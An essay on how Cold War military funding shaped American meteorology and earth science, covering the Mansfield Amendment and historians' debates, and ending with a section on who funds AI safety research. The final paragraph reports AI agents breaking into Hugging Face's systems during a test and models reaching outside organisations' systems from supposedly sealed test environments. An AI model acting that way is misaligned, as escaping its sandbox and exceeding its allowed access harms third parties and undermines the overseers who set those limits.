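Hamblin's *Arming Mother Nature* (2013) traces "catastrophic environmentalism" to planning for a third world war. Hamblin uses the term for the idea that human activity could cause natural disasters on a global scale. After 1945, planners expected a total war against whole populations and wanted to know how to use disease, famine and natural disaster against an enemy, so governments paid scientists to study how natural systems work and how they fail. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2015) adds that the military also had to learn what such a catastrophe would do to people. In Hamblin's account, studying how to damage the planet led scientists and officials to see it as vulnerable.

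MacDonald's career fits this account. His 1968 essay discussed attacking the ozone layer, six years before chemists warned that gases from spray cans might thin it. In the same essay he wrote that industrial carbon dioxide had already warmed the lower atmosphere by a few tenths of a degree Fahrenheit. He later served on the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, and then urged the Senate to seek a ban on the weapons he had described.

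Hamblin goes further and says that the discovery of global warming "would have been impossible" without American military funding, according to Dialogue Earth's *The violent side of environmentalism*. Without that funding, the discovery would probably have come later. The military helped through Gilbert Plass's calculations and the Air Force's infrared measurements, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. Charles David Keeling's record of the gas in the air began in 1958, during the International Geophysical Year, with help from the Weather Bureau.

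Secrecy is a harder problem for his argument. Planners could teach one another that the Earth was fragile, but the public could not learn this from secret documents. MacDonald's essay, which was published, is an exception. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, came before Anderson's column on rainmaking. According to the publisher's summary of *Arming Mother Nature*, which Abbey quotes, environmentalism owes more to the Pentagon than to the counterculture, a claim that is hard to defend for the movement as a whole.

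### Other roots of environmental concern

Conservation is much older than the Cold War. The National Association of Scholars' *Doomsday or Nay?*, a review of Hamblin's book, notes that John Muir founded the Sierra Club in 1892 to protect wild places. In *The Ecologic Crisis in Environment*, Olson (1967) said in lectures he gave as president of the Wilderness Society that concern for the environment begins with love for the land. Conservation explains where the environmental movement got many of its organisations and members, but it explains much less of the fear of worldwide disaster, since people can love a valley without thinking the whole planet is in danger.

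Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the harm done by pesticides, probably did more than any military study to raise public concern about the environment. Readers could see its subject in their own gardens. Carson compared pesticides with strontium-90, which readers already knew about from the arguments over nuclear fallout.

Fallout is the best link between the weapons and the public environmental movement. It showed ordinary people that something released in Nevada or the Pacific could end up in their children's milk. In 1977 the historian Donald Worster, quoted in *Ecology Breaking Bad* (2014), dated the "age of ecology" to the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945. This supports Hamblin's view that weapons changed how people saw nature, but the lesson came from the side effects of bomb tests rather than from plans for environmental war.

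During the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, scientists from dozens of countries worked together to observe the atmosphere, oceans and ice, partly using military ships and aircraft. Their measurements provided much of the evidence for later warnings about the climate.

In the late 1960s, *The Age of Effluence*, a Time essay on pollution, reported that carbon dioxide had risen by about 14 percent since 1860 and that some scientists feared melting ice caps could raise the oceans by as much as 400 feet. Military planners had imagined causing such a flood to attack an enemy, but the essay warned that people might cause it themselves by burning fuel.

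## The Mansfield Amendment and the move to civilian funding

In November 1969 Congress tried to stop the Defense Department from paying for research that had little to do with defence. Section 203 of that year's defence procurement act let the department fund a project or study only if it had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat.

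The amendment's strict wording applied to only one year's funding. The next act, passed in October 1970, required a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense judge whether a project had one. Almost any atmospheric research could meet that test, since aircraft and missiles fly through the atmosphere.

### Two fears about a single patron

Mansfield opposed the war in Vietnam, at a time when many students and professors wanted military contracts off their campuses. He also thought that universities depended too heavily on the Defense Department, and that civilian agencies should pay for long-term basic research. He wanted the research to continue, and expected the National Science Foundation (NSF) to take over much of it.

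Many scientists doubted that the NSF would get the money. They also valued having several patrons, because a proposal that one agency turned down might appeal to another. If the armed services withdrew, scientists might trade dependence on the military for dependence on the NSF. Later events gave these concerns some support. The National Academies reported in 2007 that NASA and the Defense Department had cut their basic atmospheric research over the previous five to ten years, and it expected more of the field to turn to the NSF as a result.

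The Defense Department's officials mostly did not argue with the principle. They thought that nearly everything they paid for already met it.

### Sorting 6,600 projects

In December 1969 the Defense Department ordered its agencies to review every research project and end those that failed the amendment's test. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to find out how they had carried out the order. GAO reported its findings in June 1970 in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

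| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects failed | Share failed | 1970 money in failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | None |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% | None |

The projects that failed the review accounted for $8.8 million of the department's $379 million for basic research that year, a little over 2 percent. About $6.6 million of this had already been paid out or was funding work in the services' own laboratories, so the department cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending. The one-year figure understates the loss, because most projects ran for many years and were funded annually. The 72 Air Force projects that lost 1970 funding had previously received nearly $19 million.

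Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent relationship", so the outcome depended on who reviewed the proposal. The Army's research office in Durham, North Carolina, failed 28 projects with current or future funding, and headquarters reinstated 14. Six Navy officials judged each project in turn. The first two, who knew the work best, failed 5 of 200 projects in general physics, and the Chief of Naval Research eventually failed 47. An Air Force team failed 88 projects in astronomy and astrophysics under a rule that let any one member reject a project. A senior official then reinstated 73 because the research might help communications and surveillance.

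Officials told GAO that a skilled writer could make nearly any project sound relevant. The Office of Naval Research gave its staff a list of nine acceptable functions to work into project titles and justifications. One was "Navy environment", which would cover most of meteorology and oceanography.

ARPA, which funded research for the whole Defense Department, judged that all its projects complied with the amendment, including a $9.6 million effort to develop computer tools for social scientists. Its director, Eberhardt Rechtin, told Congress that he had already pushed its research towards military uses in 1967 and 1968. The GAO was not persuaded and thought the computer project might belong with the NSF.

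### What happened to atmospheric research

The services made their deepest cuts in physics. The Air Force ended 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, including a study of solar flares and space radiation on which it had spent $2.3 million since 1953. The Navy dropped a radio astronomy project after spending $4.6 million on it over 15 years. The services also ended research on tooth decay, rabies, and the migration of whistling swans, which the Air Force had studied because aircraft might hit them.

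None of GAO's examples of projects that failed the review is about weather. Air Force leaders also ordered a second review of five fields where they distrusted the first decisions, and atmospheric science was not among them. Some atmospheric projects may still have failed, but forecasting research was easy to justify to a service whose aircraft depended on forecasts.

The NSF asked for a larger budget for fiscal year 1971, partly to rescue good projects that the Defense Department and other mission agencies had dropped. According to the National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 1971* (1972), every discipline received more money that year, though some of the increase only replaced what other agencies had withdrawn. In the atmospheric sciences, the number of grants rose from 118 to 143, and their total value rose 16 percent, from $7.9 million to $9.2 million. This was twice the rate of increase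 for NSF research grants as a whole.

The increase looks less generous when measured from 1969. The NSF spent $8.2 million on such grants that year, and prices rose by about a tenth by 1971, so the real increase was close to nothing. The largest visible gain was in aeronomy, the study of the upper atmosphere, where grants rose from $1.7 million to $2.2 million. The Air Force laboratory's best-funded contracts of the late 1940s had been in this subject, so the NSF may have begun funding some of the laboratory's former contractors, but the totals don't show who received the grants.

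The National Research Council's *Strategic Guidance for the National Science Foundation's Support of the Atmospheric Sciences* (2005) allows a longer comparison. In 1996 dollars, NSF support for the field rose from $16 million in 1958 to $54 million in 1959 and $122 million in 1972, then averaged $119 million in the late 1970s. Most of the growth therefore happened before the amendment could have had much effect, and NSF support did not keep growing through the 1970s to fill any gap in military funding.

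The shares of the other agencies are harder to establish. The National Academies' 2007 study found that it was "not easy to track down" what each agency spent on atmospheric research, and that spending outside the NSF fluctuated much more than NSF spending. Still, the shift toward civilian funding is clear enough. Around 1950 the Air Force far outspent the Weather Bureau on research contracts. By the 1972 fiscal year, the *World Weather Program*, the U.S. government's plan for taking part in worldwide observation and forecasting, came from eight agencies, including the Defense Department.

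The field grew throughout the shift from military to civilian funding. American universities awarded about 10 doctorates a year in atmospheric science in the late 1950s and 84 a year in the late 1970s. That growth would have been difficult if the military had withdrawn much of its funding and nothing had replaced it.

### Sacramento Peak and Nile Blue

The dates suggest that the Mansfield Amendment was at most one cause of the transfer of two programmes from the Defense Department to the NSF, though both transfers are often cited as results of it.

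The Air Force's solar observatory at Sacramento Peak, New Mexico, had been open since 1952. In 1969, the year of the amendment, the Air Force finished a new telescope there, one of the best in the world for seeing small features on the Sun's surface. The Air Force kept the observatory until 1976, when the NSF took it over and a consortium of universities began to run it. By then the amendment's strict wording had been gone for almost six years. According to Liebowitz, military research money grew tighter in the 1970s. In 1976 the Air Force also broke up the laboratory that had run the observatory, splitting its geophysics divisions from its electronics divisions. Tight money and the reorganisation explain the date of the transfer better than the amendment does, although the habit of asking what each project was for would have made a solar observatory harder to defend.

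The Mansfield Amendment did not stop ARPA from starting a climate modelling programme, Nile Blue, around 1970. Officials worried that the Soviet Union might change the climate, deliberately or through huge engineering works such as diverting rivers, and that the United States would be unable to predict the effects. Much of the work went to the RAND Corporation. W. Lawrence Gates, who had compared forecasting models for the Air Force in the 1950s, worked there with a global model that Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built at the University of California at Los Angeles. In the mid-1970s ARPA handed Nile Blue to the NSF, where it became part of a civilian programme in climate dynamics. ARPA often started a line of research and then looked for another agency to continue it, so it might have given Nile Blue away in any case. But climate models had little direct connection to weapons, and the change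 of opinion in Congress probably made it more urgent to find a civilian sponsor.

A third transfer, of the giant radio dish at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, is better evidence of causes that came before the amendment. The Defense Department had built the dish to study the ionosphere and had already arranged to give it to the NSF when Section 203 became law.

### How much the amendment did

Liebowitz names the amendment as one of several pressures on the Air Force's programme. The creation of NASA in 1958 and NOAA in 1970 narrowed the laboratory's work in atmospheric and space science, because each agency had legal responsibility for work that the Air Force had once done by default. She writes that the amendment had "a similarly limiting effect". The NSF had funded a national research centre since 1960, and the Defense Department's support for university research had been shrinking in real terms since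 the later 1960s, as the Vietnam War took up more of its budget.

The department cancelled too little funding in 1970 to have changed a whole field. The amendment may have had more influence by discouraging research before it began. A programme officer who had to write a statement of relevance for each project, and perhaps defend it to six superiors, had a good reason to choose safer ones. A professor who heard about this might have sent his next proposal elsewhere. Counts of terminated projects would not reflect either decision.

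The amendment probably sped up a change that was already under way, more by encouraging caution than by causing cancellations. Without it, the NSF would probably still have become the main funder of basic university research on the atmosphere, perhaps a few years later.

### What the NSF's reviewers chose

An Air Force officer had to ask whether a project would help the Air Force. At the NSF, scientists proposed their own projects, and other scientists in the field judged the proposals mainly on scientific excellence. In 1971, the NSF funded 46 percent of the research proposals it decided on, so a scientist who had lost a military contract could not count on a grant to replace it.

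Some research subjects hardly changed under civilian funding. In October 1970 researchers at Arecibo, now under the NSF, beamed radio waves into the ionosphere and heated the electrons 300 kilometres overhead by up to 300°C, or about 30 percent. The military had paid for similar studies for two decades because it relied on radio.

The biggest new emphasis was on atmospheric chemistry, including substances that people add to the air unintentionally. Research on fine particles in the stratosphere shifted in this direction. Christian Junge, a meteorologist at the Air Force laboratory, had discovered a layer of them while the Air Force was exploring the air that its missiles would cross. By 1970 scientists at the NSF's national centre were asking where the particles came from and whether people were responsible.

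The particles in the lower stratosphere were mostly sulfates, and between 1966 and early 1970 there were almost ten times as many as in 1961. Late in 1970 the amount at the lowest levels fell nearly back to the 1961 figure. A steady rise in pollution would not have reversed like this, but volcanic dust settles. The proportions of sulfur isotopes in the particles also matched those in volcanic gases. The violent eruption of Agung in Indonesia in 1963 probably caused the increase.

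The samples held about 20 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, compared with about 300 times in sea salt and 70 times in rock and soil, so neither sea spray nor dust was a likely source of the two elements. The scientists suspected volcanoes or car exhausts. Petrol then contained compounds of both elements, which kept lead from building up in engines.

This shift began before the amendment, since the centre's aircraft had started collecting particles by 1966. It was also made by a permanent institute with its own staff, not by reviewers choosing among competing proposals. Public concern about pollution was rising in those years, and the Air Force had measured ozone through a network of stations in the mid-1960s. Still, a civilian agency could fund research on whether people were changing the air without having to explain its military use.

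The NSF also funded mission-oriented research. In 1971 it spent about $42 million on applied research, roughly $10 million more than the year before, mostly through a programme called Research Applied to National Needs. That programme included weather modification, which had interested the Navy in the 1950s. In the summers of 1972 to 1974, NSF-funded teams seeded storms in Colorado to see whether they could reduce hail damage for farmers.

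### The Air Force laboratory after 1970

The laboratory began working more closely with the people who used its results. In the 1970s it studied clouds for the missile range at Kwajalein in the Pacific, where raindrops and ice crystals could erode a warhead in flight. To measure the particles, it helped develop an instrument that industry later adopted to check the air in clean rooms and that space scientists used on planetary probes. It also continued some research of wider interest, such as balloon flights in the later 1970s to measure ultraviolet light in the stratosphere.

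In the 1980s it wrote software called Tactical Decision Aids for air operations in Europe. Guided bombs found their targets by visible light, infrared or laser, and haze, cloud or a warm background could stop one kind of sensor from working but not another. The software combined the weather forecast with a description of the target's surroundings and a model of each sensor. Planners used it to see which weapon was likely to work best that day, and pilots used it to see how close they would have to fly before the weapon could lock on. Air Force weather units were using the full version by the early 1990s.

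## Did the military steer meteorology, or meteorologists the military?

Historians' debate over what military money did to American science began with physics. In 1987 Paul Forman reported that the military supplied 96 percent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, figures that Kaiser (2020) repeats in *Cold War Classroom*, an MIT lecture. (The figures presumably count the Atomic Energy Commission as military.) Forman concluded that this money caused physics to undergo "a qualitative change in its purpose and character" and enlisted most physicists in the pursuit of better weapons. Physics Today's *Cold war science* gives a later example that fits his view. The historian Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

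In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles accepts the figures and agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but he rejects the conclusion that their money corrupted physics. "Physics is what physicists do", he replied, so there was no purer physics to corrupt. He finds that physics flourished, including particle physics, which had little to do with weapons. Physicists also influenced the government. From 1951 a committee of scientists had access to the White House, and it helped to speed up the missile programme.

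According to Doel, John Krige thinks Forman and Kevles both went wrong. Forman treated state patronage as state control, and Kevles left historians with no way to say what was distinctive about the Cold War state. Kevles's slogan is too broad, because physics would still have been what physicists do if every physicist had gone to work on torpedoes. But Forman's percentages show who paid for the research, which is only weak evidence of who chose its direction.

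Seismology is a closer parallel to meteorology. Government funding for it rose about thirtyfold in the 1950s and 1960s because the United States wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Kai-Henrik Barth argues that seismologists used the money for their own research and kept control of their discipline. Michael Aaron Dennis answers that seismologists had always worked on practical problems, such as finding oil, so "there was no field to distort". Most American meteorologists before the war also did practical work, making forecasts for farmers, shippers and airlines. If Dennis is right, historians should ask what kind of field the patrons helped to build, and who went without their support.

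### The Navy and the ocean

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, has made the most detailed case that a military patron changed a science, in her work on oceanography. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of her 2021 book *Science on a Mission* in Issues in Science and Technology, describes ONR, the Navy's research office, as the field's only American patron for several decades. That is a little overstated, because the NSF existed from 1950, but ONR was certainly the dominant patron.

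Oreskes uses the submersible *Alvin* to show how such a patron works. She found that the Navy wanted the vessel for salvage and for research on underwater sound, although popular accounts credit it to scientific curiosity about the deep sea. She also found that oceanographers could not use it for basic research until it had completed three years of strategic missions. Although the Navy had steered the choice of instrument, oceanographers later used it to make a major discovery at hot springs on the sea floor, where whole communities of animals live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

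Marine biology did much worse. After the Cold War, oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the sea by timing pulses of sound across it. Marine biologists and members of the public feared that the noise would harm whales, and the oceanographers had little evidence to answer them. Few people had studied the question, since the Navy had no reason to pay for research on how its own technology affected animals. Oreskes calls such gaps "domains of ignorance". Her example is unusually convincing because she can identify what knowledge was missing, why it was missing, and when people needed it.

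Secrecy had more mixed effects. Navy surveys supplied much of the evidence for plate tectonics. But the philosophers Watkins and Ohnesorge, in their review of *Science on a Mission*, write that classifying data also delayed the theory's acceptance, because scientists with clearance could not discuss the data openly. Some mapmakers got around the rules by blurring the sea-floor data until only the broad shapes remained.

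Watkins and Ohnesorge sort Oreskes's cases by what the patron influenced: the topics scientists took up, how they pictured what they studied, who could see the data, which instruments existed, which policies scientists recommended, and how they later described their motives. Oceanographers joked about painting their projects blue, meaning they pretended their research had naval uses. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white, playing down the Navy's part afterwards. This matters for meteorology because much of the evidence that meteorologists followed their own ideas also comes from recollections, such as Edward Lorenz's account of how he found chaos and Roscoe Braham's of the Thunderstorm Project. Documents from before the military funding arrived, like Jule Charney's doctoral thesis, are safer evidence.

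The naval historian Gary Weir rejects the idea that defence money distorted science. In *The Navy, Science, and Professional History* (2017), he criticizes Oreskes (2003) and several other historians for never using ONR's own records. He interviewed Gordon Lill and Arthur Maxwell, who ran ONR's funding for geophysics in the 1950s and 1960s. They told him that there were no rules at first and that they gave money to laboratory directors they had come to trust during the war. Stricter contracts came later, under pressure from Congress. Weir has spent his career as an official historian for the Navy and an intelligence agency, so he is hardly neutral, but the flexibility he describes matches ONR's treatment of the Princeton forecasting project.

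Flexibility does not rule out neglect, because officials who fund their wartime friends will fund their friends' subjects. Weir concedes that the Navy paid little attention to marine biology and that the subject ran short of money after the war. The Navy had little use for the biologists' science, but it valued their skill at judging sea conditions. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Military's Role in Stimulating Science and Technology* describes how Mary Sears, a plankton specialist, ran the Navy's wartime oceanographic unit with a staff of mostly marine biologists, who told planners which beaches on Okinawa would have the least surf.

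### Which earth sciences grew

Ronald Doel finds that only physics received more military and government money than the earth sciences in the early Cold War. The fields that gained included atmospheric science, physical oceanography, the study of the ionosphere, terrestrial magnetism and geodesy (the measurement of the Earth's shape). Military interest in environmental biology was narrow. The Navy, for example, wanted to know where whales migrated so that it could tell them from Soviet submarines.

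Doel sees limits to the military's influence. Oil companies went on developing geophysics much as they had in the 1920s and 1930s, and M. King Hubbert, who predicted the peak of oil production while working for Shell, had no ties to the Pentagon. Military patrons also broadened some research. Doel points out in *NBA History of Science Seminar* that they funded work on how the parts of the environment affect one another, including the links between meteorology and oceanography, because missiles and future wars would depend on all of those parts.

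He also worries about the form of the ONR contract, in which a scientist describes the beginning, middle and end of the research in advance. This may push scientists, especially young ones, towards problems with quick and predictable results. The general circulation contracts at MIT are a counterexample, since nobody could have predicted where Lorenz's work would lead. However, Lorenz worked under senior men whom the Air Force already trusted.

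### Meteorologists with a programme of their own

In the doctoral thesis *Boundaries of Research*, Harper (2003) argues that scientists did the steering in meteorology itself. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, Charney and Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, used the armed services to carry out their own programme of turning forecasting into a branch of physics, in Harper's account. Turner traces this habit to the 1920s, when Rossby and Reichelderfer, then minor figures, learned to use crises to win the support of powerful outsiders.

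There is good evidence that meteorologists steered the military. Rossby's curriculum and Charney's filtering both began before the military money arrived, and Rossby found another air force to pay for the same programme in Sweden. Reichelderfer, who arranged the ENIAC runs, had been a naval weather officer for about twenty years before he took over the Weather Bureau, so he knew how to talk to the services. His naval background also makes "civilian leadership" a slightly too simple description of his role.

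Harper and Oreskes contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Harper looks at the people who got the money and finds that they did what they wanted, while Oreskes looks for the research that nobody did. They can both be right about meteorology. The Air Force had no need to redirect Rossby, because he wanted to study the upper winds and it wanted to fly in them. A meteorologist with an equally clear programme for predicting crop yields would have been much less useful to the military.

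### Ten cases side by side

| Case | Who proposed it | Who chose the method | What was secret | What the patron received | What science received | When the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime training | Army Air Corps | Universities, though the Army set the length | Weather radar | About 6,200 officers, over 1,800 of them surplus | A generation trained in physics | Classes ended in 1944; the GI Bill paid veterans' tuition |
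| Thunderstorm Project | Weather Bureau, under pressure from Congress and the airlines | Horace Byers's team | Nothing known | Advice for pilots | The life cycle of a storm cell | Civilian agencies ran similar campaigns |
| Princeton project | John von Neumann and Vladimir Zworykin | Charney | Weapons calculations on the same computer | Numerical methods and trial forecasts | Filtered equations | The Joint Unit took up daily forecasting |
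| Joint Unit | Committee of the three weather services | The unit's meteorologists | Little | Useful daily forecasts from about 1958 | A catalogue of model errors | It continued; the partners split in 1958 |
| MIT circulation and statistics contracts | Probably the professors | Victor Starr and Lorenz | Nothing known | Knowledge of high-altitude winds | The energy cycle; the limits of prediction | The Air Force was still funding Lorenz in 1982 |
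| Air Force radar and infrared research | Air Force laboratory | Its own scientists | Some applied reports | Storm detection and data for sensors | Doppler methods; the HITRAN database | Civilian agencies had already adopted the radar methods |
| Fallout research | AEC and Air Force | Willard Libby, Lester Machta and others | The main survey until 1956; amounts in the stratosphere | Detection of Soviet tests; estimates of risk | Tracers for air, sea and plants | The NSF paid for most of the ocean survey |
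| Hurricane seeding | General Electric, then the Weather Bureau | Project scientists, with Navy flares | A trial in 1958 | No proven way to weaken a storm | Research aircraft; knowledge of eyewalls | NOAA kept flying without seeding |
| Military weather satellites | National Reconnaissance Office | Air Force officers and RCA | The programme until 1973; its spy role for longer | More cloud-free spy photographs | Cloud pictures; a sea-ice record | Sea-ice researchers moved to a Japanese satellite |
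| Rainmaking over Laos | Pentagon research office | Navy laboratory | Almost everything until the early 1970s | No rain that anyone could verify | Almost nothing | Flights ended in 1972 and a treaty followed |

Scientists and engineers chose the methods in every case, although for the satellites, the rainmaking and the infrared research they mostly worked for the patron. Military bodies or the AEC proposed the work in about half the cases. Patrons started the three most secret ones, fallout, satellites and rainmaking, for their own purposes. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar whose 1984 case studies the Federation of American Scientists describes, wrote that "military R&D is guided and directed". Weather modification was one of his cases. His phrase fits the rainmaking flights very well but hardly fits Starr's study of why the westerlies keep blowing.

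How much freedom the scientists had made little difference to the scientific value of the results. Civilian researchers had almost no say in the design of the satellite programme, but they used its microwave measurements for decades. The hurricane researchers had considerable freedom and spent many flights on an idea that didn't work.

### Users, suppliers and the makers of hazards

The Air Force used the forecasts it funded, so it wanted them to be accurate, and it could check them against the next day's weather. It could therefore leave the physics to the meteorologists, and it mainly influenced which heights, places and hours they forecast. People who needed other kinds of forecast were served less well. The Joint Unit's most successful early product was a map of the airflow about 5,500 metres up, which was much more useful to bomber crews than to farmers waiting for rain. Military preference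 explains only part of this, because rain was also much harder to calculate.

A patron can unintentionally shape findings through the equipment it lends. Byers chose his own question about thunderstorms, but the borrowed aircraft and airfields partly determined where and how high his team could take measurements, which is probably one reason it missed the most severe storms. Military equipment also shaped hurricane research. The Navy's flares made it practical to seed an eyewall before anyone had measured whether the clouds held enough supercooled water.

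The AEC's own tests produced the fallout that it paid scientists to study. It funded much of the evidence against Libby's estimates, but it had a strong interest in what the public heard and when. The Defense Department, a second patron with less at stake in those estimates, helped most to correct them, though it too was slow to release its results. The cloud seeding over Laos had no second patron, and the military both ordered the flights and judged how well they had worked.

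Dennis has asked, in Weir's paraphrase, whether people would have accepted global warming sooner if the Navy had released its climate data earlier. Nobody can say, but the question shows that secrecy can do harm even when no one is hiding anything embarrassing.

### Subjects that went short

Most of the evidence that meteorology neglected some subjects is evidence that others grew, and a subject can shrink as a share of a field without losing researchers. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers study farm weather, and the Air Force then pays for 400 more to study the upper air. Farm weather falls from 20 percent of the field to 4 percent, but the same 20 people still study it. The new money did harm only if it drew away people who would otherwise have studied something else. This is plausible for the 1950s, when meteorology had so few doctoral students that any working on an Air Force contract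 were unavailable for other research.

Agricultural weather probably did become a lower priority, but this shift began with civil aviation before the war. In 1940 President Roosevelt moved the Weather Bureau from the Department of Agriculture to the Department of Commerce, which also dealt with civil aviation. Military money then reinforced a change that airlines and officials had begun.

Work on drought attracted money when it served another purpose. Doel writes that the secret American mission to seed clouds over Bihar, India, in the mid-1960s began at the highest levels of government, and that its planners saw it as a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The mission aimed to make rain, not to find out why the monsoon fails.

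Air pollution fits the theory better, since atmospheric chemistry grew into a major subject under civilian funding. But public concern was rising at the same time and may have mattered more than the change of patron. The military also paid attention to some issues that people now call environmental. Florida State University's *FSU expert available for context on early climate change research* (2022) quotes Doel as saying that defence officials were hearing about climate change as a security issue within two years of the war's end. Their worry in 1947 was that a warmer Arctic would help Soviet shipping and farming.

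The tropics are the hardest case to judge. The first numerical models did not cover them, and the first military satellites left gaps there, although the services fought in the Pacific and in Vietnam and had every reason to want tropical forecasts. Scientists would have started further north whoever funded them, because tropical winds were harder to calculate and weather stations were scarce over tropical oceans. The early models' wind formula divides by the Coriolis parameter, which is small near the equator, so errors in the data have a larger effect there. An error of 10 metres in the height of a pressure surface over a distance of 500 km makes the calculated wind wrong by about 2 metres a second at 45 degrees north and by nearly 8 at 10 degrees.

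To show that military funding caused the neglect, a historian would need to find good proposals on drought or smog that the services turned down and nobody else took up, or scientists who dropped such subjects when they got a military contract. A fall in the number of papers on these subjects would also help if it began in the late 1940s, but not if it began in the 1930s. ONR's records are the obvious place to look, and Weir says that most of its records on the environmental sciences are no longer secret. But they would not include proposals that scientists never wrote because they knew the services would reject them.

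### Why the counterfactual is hard

No one can know for certain how meteorology would have developed without the Air Force's money. *Sunny with a chance of traffic* (Herman 2022), a sociology thesis, describes the same problem for the space race: companies might have developed the same products without it, and there is no agreement on how much credit a government deserves for inventions that later build on its research. In meteorology, the obvious alternative funders are the airlines, which would probably have paid for better forecasts of high-altitude winds but would have been much less likely to pay for von Neumann's computer or flights into the stratosphere.

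Herman offers a partial answer by comparing two technologies. The federal government kept paying for research on weather forecasting while the forecasts were still poor. It withdrew its support for car navigation systems by the early 1970s, and the technology stalled for nearly thirty years, until satellite positioning revived it in the 1990s. Herman concludes that governments strongly influence which topics scientists choose but do not slow the growth of knowledge, because scientists move on quickly from a bad investment. Two technologies are a small sample, and weather forecasting had civilian sponsors as well. The positioning satellites were also a military system, so both cases involved the armed services.

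Comparing the United States with Britain or Sweden helps to show the effect of a smaller budget, but not what meteorologists would have done without a military patron. Britain spent less and started later, but its Meteorological Office belonged to the Air Ministry, and Sweden's forecasts depended on its air force. Since scientists abroad were reaching Charney's equations independently, American money probably mattered more for the machines and observations than for the ideas.

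It may be more useful to compare fields within one country, or the same scientists before and after a patron left. When the Cold War ended and Navy money fell sharply, oceanographers turned towards environmental problems, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. That is strong evidence that the Navy had influenced what they studied, although climate change was becoming a public issue in the same years. American meteorologists never lost military funding so suddenly, because the NSF had been paying for a growing share of their research for more than a decade before Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It is therefore harder to tell which of their interests came from military patronage and which they would have had anyway.

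## How AI companies and security agencies fund AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by doing things their developers never intended. Alignment research aims to make systems reliably do what their developers want, and evaluation research tests what systems can do and how they behave. Much of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs, governments and charities also fund outside researchers.

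### Money in late 2026

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The amount spent on research may be much smaller, because companies can revise such plans and "AI safety" can include the routine work of blocking dangerous requests.

Estimates of how many people work in the field are just as uncertain. The same article repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do) and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The safety figure is hard to believe, because Britain's AI Security Institute alone has recruited over 100 technical staff, and METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 25.

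The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's civilian science department. In July 2025 it launched a grant fund with other backers, and its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, and Canadian and Australian government bodies.

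Some of the support comes as computing. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as the suppliers, and DIGIT values the cloud credits at up to £5 million. The fund gave out £27 million in its first round, or about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. Anthropic plans to spend more than five times that amount every year.

More than 800 applications competed for the 60 grants (Griffin 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*), a success rate of about 7.5 percent. The NSF's rate in 1971 was 46 percent. A new fund in a fashionable field attracts weak applications too, but the other 740 were probably not all weak. The institute has also given 20 smaller grants for protecting hospitals, banks and other systems that use AI. Each is worth up to £200,000 (UK AI Security Institute, *Strengthening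 AI Resilience*), so they total £4 million at most.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has given grants to independent researchers through its AI Safety Fund. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has long funded safety research at universities and nonprofits. The United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, mainly tests models and writes guidance. DARPA (as ARPA is now called) and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, have funded research on AI models that an enemy has tricked or tampered with.

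Evaluators, the small organisations that test the labs' models, rely heavily on philanthropy. METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, by the British institute, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning that the companies let it run their models without charge. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

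### The September pledges

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained access to outside organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

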